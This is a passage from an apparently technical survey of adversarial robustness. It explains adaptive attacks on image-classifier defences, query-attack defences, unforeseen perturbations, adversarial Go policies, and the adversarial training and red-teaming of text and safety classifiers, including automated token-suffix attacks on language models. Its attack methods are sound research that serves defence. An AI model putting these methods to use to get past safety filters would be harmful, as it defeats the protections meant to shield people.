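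*h<sub>t</sub>*(*x*′) − max<sub>*i* ≠ *t*</sub> *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*′)

This is positive only when the classifier predicts *t*, so the attack no longer wastes its limited changes on raising scores that don't matter.

Detectors of adversarial examples failed too. One adds noise to the input and checks for unusual changes in the class scores, and its developers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It can detect PGD attacks because they make the network abnormally confident. So Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image *x<sub>t</sub>* of another class and searched for a permitted change that would give the input similar scores, by minimising ‖*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)‖². Once they also averaged over the detector's noise, the detector caught none of their attacks, and every attack fooled the classifier.

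"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" used only existing techniques to break thirteen defences, but no single technique would have worked on all of them. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

### What AutoAttack does

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein developed it after finding two weaknesses in ordinary PGD.

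PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can make the attack fail. Auto-PGD is a version that adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point found so far.

PGD also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. With two classes, that gradient is

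∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L* = (1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*) (∇<sub>*x*</sub> *z*<sub>other</sub> − ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *z<sub>y</sub>*)

If the correct class leads by 2, *p<sub>y</sub>* is 0.88 and the first factor is 0.12. Now multiply all the scores by 100. Every prediction stays the same, but the lead is 200 and the factor is about 10<sup>−87</sup>, which a computer using the usual precision stores as zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

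−(*z<sub>y</sub>* − max<sub>*i* ≠ *y*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>*) / (*z*<sub>(1)</sub> − *z*<sub>(3)</sub>)

where *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 7 and 4 with the first class correct, it is −3/6, or −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 network with vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a version of the new loss.

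AutoAttack runs these four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 of them, and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models that don't use randomness. All but one had a lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

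Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD in 2017. For the network they released, whose clean accuracy differs slightly from the one in the paper, the reported figure was 47.04%. Athalye and colleagues also measured 47% in 2018. In 2020, robust accuracy was 44.75% and 44.28% under the two Auto-PGD attacks, 44.75% under FAB and 53.10% under Square Attack. The attacks combined lowered it to 44.04%, less than any single attack did, because they succeeded on partly different images. Three years of better attacks had therefore reduced this network's robust accuracy by about three percentage points.

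Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It isn't adapted to the particular defence being tested, which is why it could fail against dummy classes. It can also lower accuracy a lot and still fall far short of what a stronger attack would achieve. On a k-winners network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for nearly all of that drop, while FAB found no adversarial examples.

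Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy to 0.16% on a k-winners network, for which a similar claim had been made. Such a network keeps only the largest values in a layer, and a tiny change to the input can alter which values those are. The loss therefore jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. They averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps and find the direction in which the loss rose overall.

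### Averaging over randomness

Some defences make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The gradient then differs from run to run, and a step that raises the loss in one run may lower it in the next. An attacker can aim at the average loss over the random choices *r* instead, and estimate its gradient from *n* runs:

∇<sub>*x*</sub> E<sub>*r*</sub>[*L<sub>r</sub>*(*x*)] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*<sub>*r<sub>i</sub>*</sub>(*x*)

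An attacker can overcome a defence's randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss at an average rate of 0.1, but the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 400 runs has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. The attack then works, although it takes 400 times as much computation.

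Randomness of this kind hides harmful changes without removing them. A single noisy gradient may not lead an attacker to a permitted change that, once found, fools the classifier in 95% of its random runs. The developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled the choices instead and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten runs out of ten.

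The averaging has to happen at each step of the attack. The developers of mixup inference averaged the finished perturbations from many separate attacks, each of which failed. When Tramèr's team computed the gradient through the whole random blending procedure at each step, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

A hand-built attack that averaged over 40 random masks lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained ME-Net from 50% to 32%. A network of the same design with plain adversarial training keeps more than 40%. ME-Net's randomness had probably also weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack, the standard tool, to random defences by averaging 20 gradients per step. It did better than the hand-built attack, lowering the accuracy of adversarially trained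 ME-Net to 26.3%.

Random choices can also add a weakness. One of the thirteen defences misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered handwritten digits in any given run. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one error.

Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but its guarantee holds even against an attacker who averages over the noise perfectly.

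### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that appeared to match or beat the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The paper reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, these figures rose to 78% and 51%, which are higher than the best on the RobustBench leaderboard.

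Their network classifies a stack of copies of the image at four resolutions, altered with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It makes a separate prediction from each of several inner layers, since an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class. An attacker therefore gains little by fooling one layer badly.

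Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that the robustness was real. When they altered an image, with no limit on the size of the change, to make the network assign it to a particular class, the image developed features of that class that a person could recognise. The same often happens with adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked it on 100 test images per dataset, with a limit of 8/255:

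| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. CrossMax had kept the attack from finding the harmful changes.

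A simple check would have shown that the original test was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the last layer of the network so that every image was certain to have a harmful change nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found a harmful change in only 60% of cases. Many robust networks produce the recognisable features, but producing them doesn't prove that a network is robust.

The test used only 100 images, so the 11% accuracy is uncertain by about six points either way, but the drop from 61.8% is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the adversarially trained version because its developers hadn't released the models or the training code.

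In the first version of the attackers' report, a bug allowed changes to the images up to ten times larger than the limit, and Fort discovered it. For the corrected test, one program saved the altered images and a separate program ran the defence on them.

### Language models that break defences

If adaptive attacks take expert work, most defences will never get a thorough test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could do that work. The best agent, a language model that can run code and revise its attack, broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

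Agents could already automate some adaptive attacks in early 2025, though most real defences survived. Newer models may well do better. A developer who runs such an agent before publishing could catch some faults with little effort. But a defence that the agent fails to break could still be unsound, since the agent breaks only one real defence in five.

### Defences against query attacks

A company that offers a classifier online can keep its weights secret and alter the scores it returns. An attacker without the weights often works by trial and error, keeping each small change that lowers the margin *M*, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. A defence from 2022 called AAA misreports that margin without changing the predicted class. Its first version divided the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reversed the direction within each one:

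reported margin = 2τ⌊*M*/τ⌋ + τ − *M*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 4, true margins of 7, 6 and 5 become 5, 6 and 7. The attacker's progress looks like failure, and he throws away his best changes. But once he knows the trick he can keep the changes that raise the reported margin. The next version of AAA therefore mixed rising and falling intervals.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got past that version with an attack that reverses direction after a while without progress, which cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their replacement defence switches between rising and falling so often within each interval that, they argue, an attacker can't tell which way to go. In their tests on ImageNet, it outperformed AAA, including under adaptive attacks.

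Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object to the many defences that add random noise to the scores, since an attacker can average the noise away. Their method has no randomness. For each input it looks for scores *p̃* close to the true scores *p*, with the same top class, that make the gradient an attacker would estimate point as far as possible from the real one:

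minimise ∇*M*(*x*) · ∇*M̃*(*x*), subject to ‖*p* − *p̃*‖<sub>1</sub> ≤ ξ

Here *M̃* is the margin computed from the reported scores, and ξ limits the total distortion. The paper reports lower attack success rates than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Both sets of results come from the defences' own developers. Neither defence changes any predicted class, so every adversarial example for the original classifier still works, and the classifier itself is no more robust. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on an attacker who looks only at the predicted class. Such attacks usually need more queries, so these defences can make an attack slower and more expensive, which may be enough if the company also limits queries.

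### A checklist for robustness claims

1. Threat model. The claim should give the largest permitted change and how it is measured, and state whether the attacker has the weights, knows the defence, and can query it. Be wary of limits on his patience. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence that makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one hasn't increased robustness.

2. Strength of the attack. AutoAttack is the minimum. Look for hundreds of steps, several starting points, and evidence that further steps no longer lower accuracy. There should be at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. If the permitted change grows without limit, accuracy should fall to zero.

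3. Adaptation to the defence. Someone should have designed an attack after the defence was final, covering every added step and averaging over any randomness. If that attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, it is probably a poor attack. The paper should also report how the same network does with plain adversarial training, since several defences turned out to make it worse.

4. Independent testing. Other people need the code and the trained weights to attack a defence properly. Check how many images they used and whether a separate program confirmed that the altered images stayed within the limit. Until outsiders have tried, treat the developers' robust accuracy as provisional, especially if it is much higher than that of adversarially trained networks.

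## Attacks of a kind the training did not include

A defence can satisfy this whole checklist and still fail against an attacker who alters images in a way the training did not include. Adversarial training makes a network robust to the set of perturbations its developer chose. The network is less robust to changes outside that set, sometimes not robust at all, and real attackers can choose their own changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

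### A larger limit or a different measure

On MNIST, adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 of the pixel range gives about 90% robust accuracy. At a limit of 0.4 the same network has very little robustness, according to Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A likely reason is visible in the network's first layer, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined. For a pixel of brightness *x*, one of its filters computes approximately

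max(0, 1.34 (*x* − 0.3))

Most MNIST pixels are fully black (0) or fully white (1). If an attacker brightens a black pixel to 0.3, the filter still outputs zero, so the change doesn't reach the rest of the network. At 0.4 the filter outputs 0.13, and at 1 it outputs 0.94. Its threshold therefore matches the limit used in training almost exactly.

An attacker can also get past the defence by changing a few pixels a lot. When Tramèr and Boneh limited the sum of all the changes to 10 times the pixel range, instead of limiting each change to 0.3 of that range, accuracy under attack fell from 91.1% to 12.1%.

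They found the same weakness on CIFAR-10. A network trained with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value had 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but 16.4% when the limit was instead a total change of 2,000/255 across all values. That total is enough to switch only about eight of the 3,072 brightness values from black to full, and is about a sixth of the total from changing every value by 4/255. Accuracy was 8.7% when the attacker could either use the per-pixel attack or rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels.

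Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained each CIFAR-10 network against one kind of change and tested it against four. Warping moves pixels slightly to bend the picture, and recolouring shifts its colours. Distance means the same here as it does for the certified radius.

| Trained against | No attack | 8/255 per pixel | Distance 1 | Warping | Recolouring |
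|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Per-pixel changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| Changes limited by distance | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

Robustness sometimes carries over to other kinds of attack. Training against per-pixel changes protects fairly well against recolouring but hardly helps against warping, and training against warping helps with almost nothing else. The 19.2% is notable because the attack is limited to a distance of 1, while changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. The attack makes a smaller change by this measure, but it can concentrate that change where it does the most damage.

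### Fog, snow and compression

Kang and colleagues built attacks that look like natural damage. Their fog attack adjusts the settings of a standard fog-drawing program to raise the network's error. Their snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes for the same purpose, and light snow arranged this way did more harm than heavy random snow.

They trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. To compare attacks of different strengths, they gave each network a score:

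score = 100 × (its accuracy, summed over six sizes of attack) / (the best accuracy from training against that attack, summed over the same sizes)

A network's score is its average accuracy as a percentage of the average for networks trained against the attack being tested, so a network that averages 30% where those networks average 60% scores 50. The table shows scores for networks trained against per-pixel changes. Its last column averages six attacks not used in training: fog, snow, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, a striped noise pattern, and changes whose sum is limited.

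| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score, per-pixel attack | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against per-pixel changes of up to 4/255 helped against all the attacks. Beyond 8/255, it made the networks more vulnerable to the other attacks, but a developer who tested only with per-pixel changes would have thought the 16/255 network was the best of the six.

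Training against changes limited by distance did better, with a mean score of up to 50.7, and improved resistance to every attack except fog. Some random augmentation also helped. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, raised an ordinary network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2. It protects much less than adversarial training, but it slightly raised clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowers.

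### Training on several kinds of attack at once

A developer who expects several kinds of attack can run all of them at each training step and train on whichever altered image has the highest loss:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*k*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ<sub>*k*</sub>, *y*) ]

Here δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the change that attack *k* finds. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks, so four take about four times as long as one.

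Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can resist two different kinds of attack at once. Their proof uses nearly the same data as the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The attacker in that example can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. A second attacker, whose changes may total at most 2, can reverse the strong feature but can't change the weak ones nearly enough to reverse them.

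Now suppose that an input has a strong feature pointing to class +1 and weak features pointing to class −1. It could be a +1 input whose weak features the first attacker reversed, or a −1 input whose strong feature the second attacker reversed. The two cases look the same, so any answer is right in one and wrong in the other. It follows that

accuracy against the first attacker + accuracy against the second ≤ 100%

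and always giving the same answer already achieves 50% against each.

The results on photographs are better. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against both the 4/255 attack and the attack that limits the sum of the changes. Its accuracies were 65.7% and 62.5%, compared with 71.0% and 66.2% for networks trained only against the attack they were tested on. When the attacker could pick the more damaging of the two attacks for each image, the network's accuracy was 61.1%. Kang and colleagues found that combining per-pixel and distance attacks in training doubled the computation but raised the mean score on their six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

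On MNIST, a network trained against three measures of change at once kept a surprisingly low 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them. This was partly due to the brightness filter described above. The filter has zero slope for pixels below 0.3, so gradients don't show an attacker which black pixels to brighten. The network trained only against per-pixel changes kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD limited to a distance of 2, but only 14.0% under an attack that uses just the predicted class. Plain adversarial training can therefore produce a network whose gradients are useful to the attack used in training but useless to another. The network trained against all three measures also learned to produce useless gradients, which gave it a low training loss without making it robust to all three.

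An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted per-pixel change. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both kinds had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Nobody can list every kind of change in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to train against any change that people would not notice. This requires a measure of how different two images look, and they used one called LPIPS. It runs both images through a neural network, collects the values from the network's inner layers, rescales them, and takes the distance between the two resulting lists:

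*d*(*x*, *x*′) = ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖

To check the measure, they showed people about 2,800 pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Most pairs were a photograph and its attacked version. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image network, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed each attack. Even an untrained network gave a better measure than the ordinary distance between pixel values.

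The attack looks for an image *x*′ that maximises

max<sub>*i* ≠ *y*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*′) − *z<sub>y</sub>*(*x*′) − λ max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*′) − ε)

The first two terms are the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. The last is zero while the image stays within the limit ε and grows once it goes beyond, and the attack adjusts λ until the result fits. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in the usual training loop. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with training on all four earlier attacks for comparison:

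| Training | No attack | 8/255 per pixel | Distance 1 | Warping | Recolouring | Worst of the four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| All four, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, LPIPS from the network in training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
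| Perceptual, LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The third network did about as well as the second, although it never trained on any of the four attacks and took a quarter of the time to train. The fourth did even better under attack, but lost another 11 points of clean accuracy. Both were clearly worse against per-pixel changes than a network trained only for those (49.0%).

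On 100 classes of ImageNet, with JPEG changes as a fifth attack, perceptual training kept 32.5% accuracy against the worst of the five. Training on distance kept 12.3%, and training on per-pixel changes kept 0.5%.

The results in the last column are the main objection to calling this a solution. Under the perceptual attack, the best CIFAR-10 network had 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet network had 2.4%, even though both had trained on a version of that attack. Laidlaw and colleagues also leave out changes that people can see but would disregard, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

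### Ignoring changes that matter

A network trained to ignore small changes can also ignore one that alters the true class. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) mainly study this error, which they call excessive invariance. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust network still classifies the image as a 3.

To make such images automatically, they took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that digit as far as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of images. With a limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded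 on 37% and the handmade changes on 88%.

One published network came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 of the automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the labels people gave on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it rests on the false assumption that no change of up to 0.4 alters the digit.

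Ordinary networks made this mistake less often. Among the images whose label had changed within the limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. The set was small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks with increasing limits. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more, so its invariance extended to changes larger than its training limit, although its robustness did not.

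Choosing the limit more carefully helps only partly. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 0.25 away from a certain digit, while a harmless change, such as a slightly thicker stroke, moves the digit by 0.5. With a limit below 0.25, the network may still misclassify the digit with the thicker stroke. With a limit of 0.5, it has to give the image of the other class the digit's label, which is wrong. A measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this problem, but constructing one is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly by finding the closest labelled example. LPIPS only approximates such a measure.

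MNIST is unusual because networks can resist very large changes to its images. On CIFAR-10, the human study described earlier found only about 7% of attacked images invalid at 8/255. However, some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255, which is enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

### Robust networks and human judgement

If adversarial training taught a network to rely on the same features as people, it might protect against attacks that nobody has thought of. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet networks. For each pair of networks, they searched the images that a generator can produce for ones that the first network confidently put in class *A* and the second in class *B*. The search minimised

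−log *p*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) − log *p*<sub>2</sub>(*B*)

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities from the two networks. It used no gradients, so obfuscated gradients could not mislead it. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, for example "lion" and "race car", for 1,008 such images.

On the images it was used to make, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average is near 50% partly because of the design, since the two networks used to make each image always give opposite answers and a person must side with one of them. The experiment also showed that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the rest, and that the search could find images on which people mostly agree and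 a robust network is confidently wrong.

The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are a fairer measure of the gap. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were still chosen to be difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### Malware

As the Cylance case showed, an attacker can alter malware in any way that keeps it working, so a pixel limit cannot describe the perturbation set. In 2019, William Fleshman won a contest in evading malware detectors at the DEF CON hacking conference. He added text to the files and achieved a 100% success rate.

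Adversarial training is harder to apply here because many detectors first convert the file into a list of measurements, such as its total size, the size of any data appended to the end, and how random its bytes look. PGD can compute which measurements to change, but a working program with the resulting values may not exist. For example, appending 1,000 bytes raises both the total size and the size of the appended data by 1,000. If an attack raises one and lowers the other, appending can't produce the resulting file. A detector trained on such impossible files may learn to resist attacks that never happen.

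CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes a simpler method, which is closer to noise augmentation. For each training file *x*, the developer makes a twin *x*′ with random text appended, and adds a penalty when the two produce different values inside the network:

*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + λ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖

Here *h* stands for those inner values. In tests on a public collection of files, networks trained this way detected more of the files with random text appended than the baseline did, at every penalty strength tried. A λ of 0.01 or 0.001 worked well, while larger values made the detector worse overall.

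The training and the evasion test both used random text, so the gain may not extend to text an attacker picks, such as the Cylance strings. CrowdStrike expected the method to work for other padding, such as unused program sections, but could not test this properly because the software that reads the files rejected the altered ones.

Excessive invariance is also a danger here. Malware can keep its harmful code in data appended to a file, so a detector that has learned to ignore all such data could miss it.

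### A test on Go

Go programs show what happens when the attacker may make any legal move, though they are not classifiers. KataGo, one of the strongest, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. This opponent steers the game towards positions where a group of stones forms a closed loop, which KataGo misjudges. It could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to beat several top programs the same way without a computer's help.

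KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the training games KataGo played against itself started from hand-written positions based on the attack. As online players found more such positions, the developers added them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new opponents trained against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had been through a year of adversarial training. One of them won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones again and again, without any loop. New opponents also beat a stronger network from May 2024.

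This defence resembles training on precomputed attacks, since the developers collected known losing positions and did not look for new ones against each version of the network. The attackers looked for new attacks against the finished network. More search during play helped KataGo against the stone-giving attack, which worked less well at high search settings than the loop attacks do. A human expert could reproduce the new attacks, so an opponent doesn't need the computing power it took to find them.

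## Adversarial training of text and safety classifiers

An attacker who writes text has almost as much freedom as KataGo's opponent. With images, a developer can limit the change to 8/255 per pixel and expect nearly every picture to keep its true class. Text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a translation into French changes every word and keeps the meaning, so a limit on the number of changed words would permit the first change and forbid the second. A real attacker can use any wording that still does the harm. No formula can determine whether a reworded threat is still a threat, so often only a person can judge.

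The search is also harder in text. PGD can change a pixel's value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". An attack can use the gradient to guess which replacements would raise the loss, but it must then run the model on each candidate to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> ways to fill ten positions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, a well-known method, needs 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a string of 20 tokens.

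People are still better than automated attacks at defeating text models, although automated attacks do far better than people on images. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on some of the same defended language models. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

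### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested whether adversarial training could make a text classifier's failures extremely rare (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if it introduced a physical injury to anyone. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a failure. The task was artificial, but it let ordinary people recognise failures.

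The team first trained the classifier on labelled passages from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that they thought contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

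| Source of training passages | Number | Share labelled as injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated continuations | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The true label of a text is often open to dispute. Fewer than half of the first-round passages received the label "injurious", although their writers believed they contained an injury.

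Each time the team added attacks to the training set, they removed the same number of ordinary passages, so more data can't explain the results. They then measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find a new failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

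The training roughly halved the number of failures a contractor with the tool could find in an eight-hour day, from 37 to about 18. The remaining failures seemed less serious. A researcher who rated ten from each classifier, without knowing which was which, found that those from the final one more often implied an injury than described it. But team members who attacked the classifier found worse failures than the contractors did, so the contractors' results understate what a skilled attacker could do.

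Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. The training had therefore removed only some of the original weaknesses and added few new ones.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these, and each retrained classifier missed two or three. Random testing can't distinguish between classifiers that fail so rarely, so the team measured how long it took to find a failure.

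These low failure rates came from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any passage to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. That matters little in a story generator, which can propose another sentence, and readers judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones. The same rejection rate would make an e-mail filter useless, because it would throw away a quarter of legitimate messages.

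In his retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler writes that the project originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as its builders could tell. Doubling the search time is a modest result by comparison.

### More rounds and larger models

Human attackers are expensive, so three rounds is a lot for a project like Ziegler's. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used automated attacks instead, which let them run many rounds on many models. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Their attacks add a short string of tokens to the text to change the classifier's answer.

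Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images. This may be because these text attacks only add text, so a classifier can learn to ignore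 a strange string and still use everything it needs from the original message.

Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example costs more to process. Howe and colleagues also asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. Within the range they tested, the relationship is roughly

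attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)<sup>*s*</sup>

with *s* below 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much on adversarial training would only double the attacker's costs. Larger models did start from a better position, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. That depends on models much larger than any they trained.

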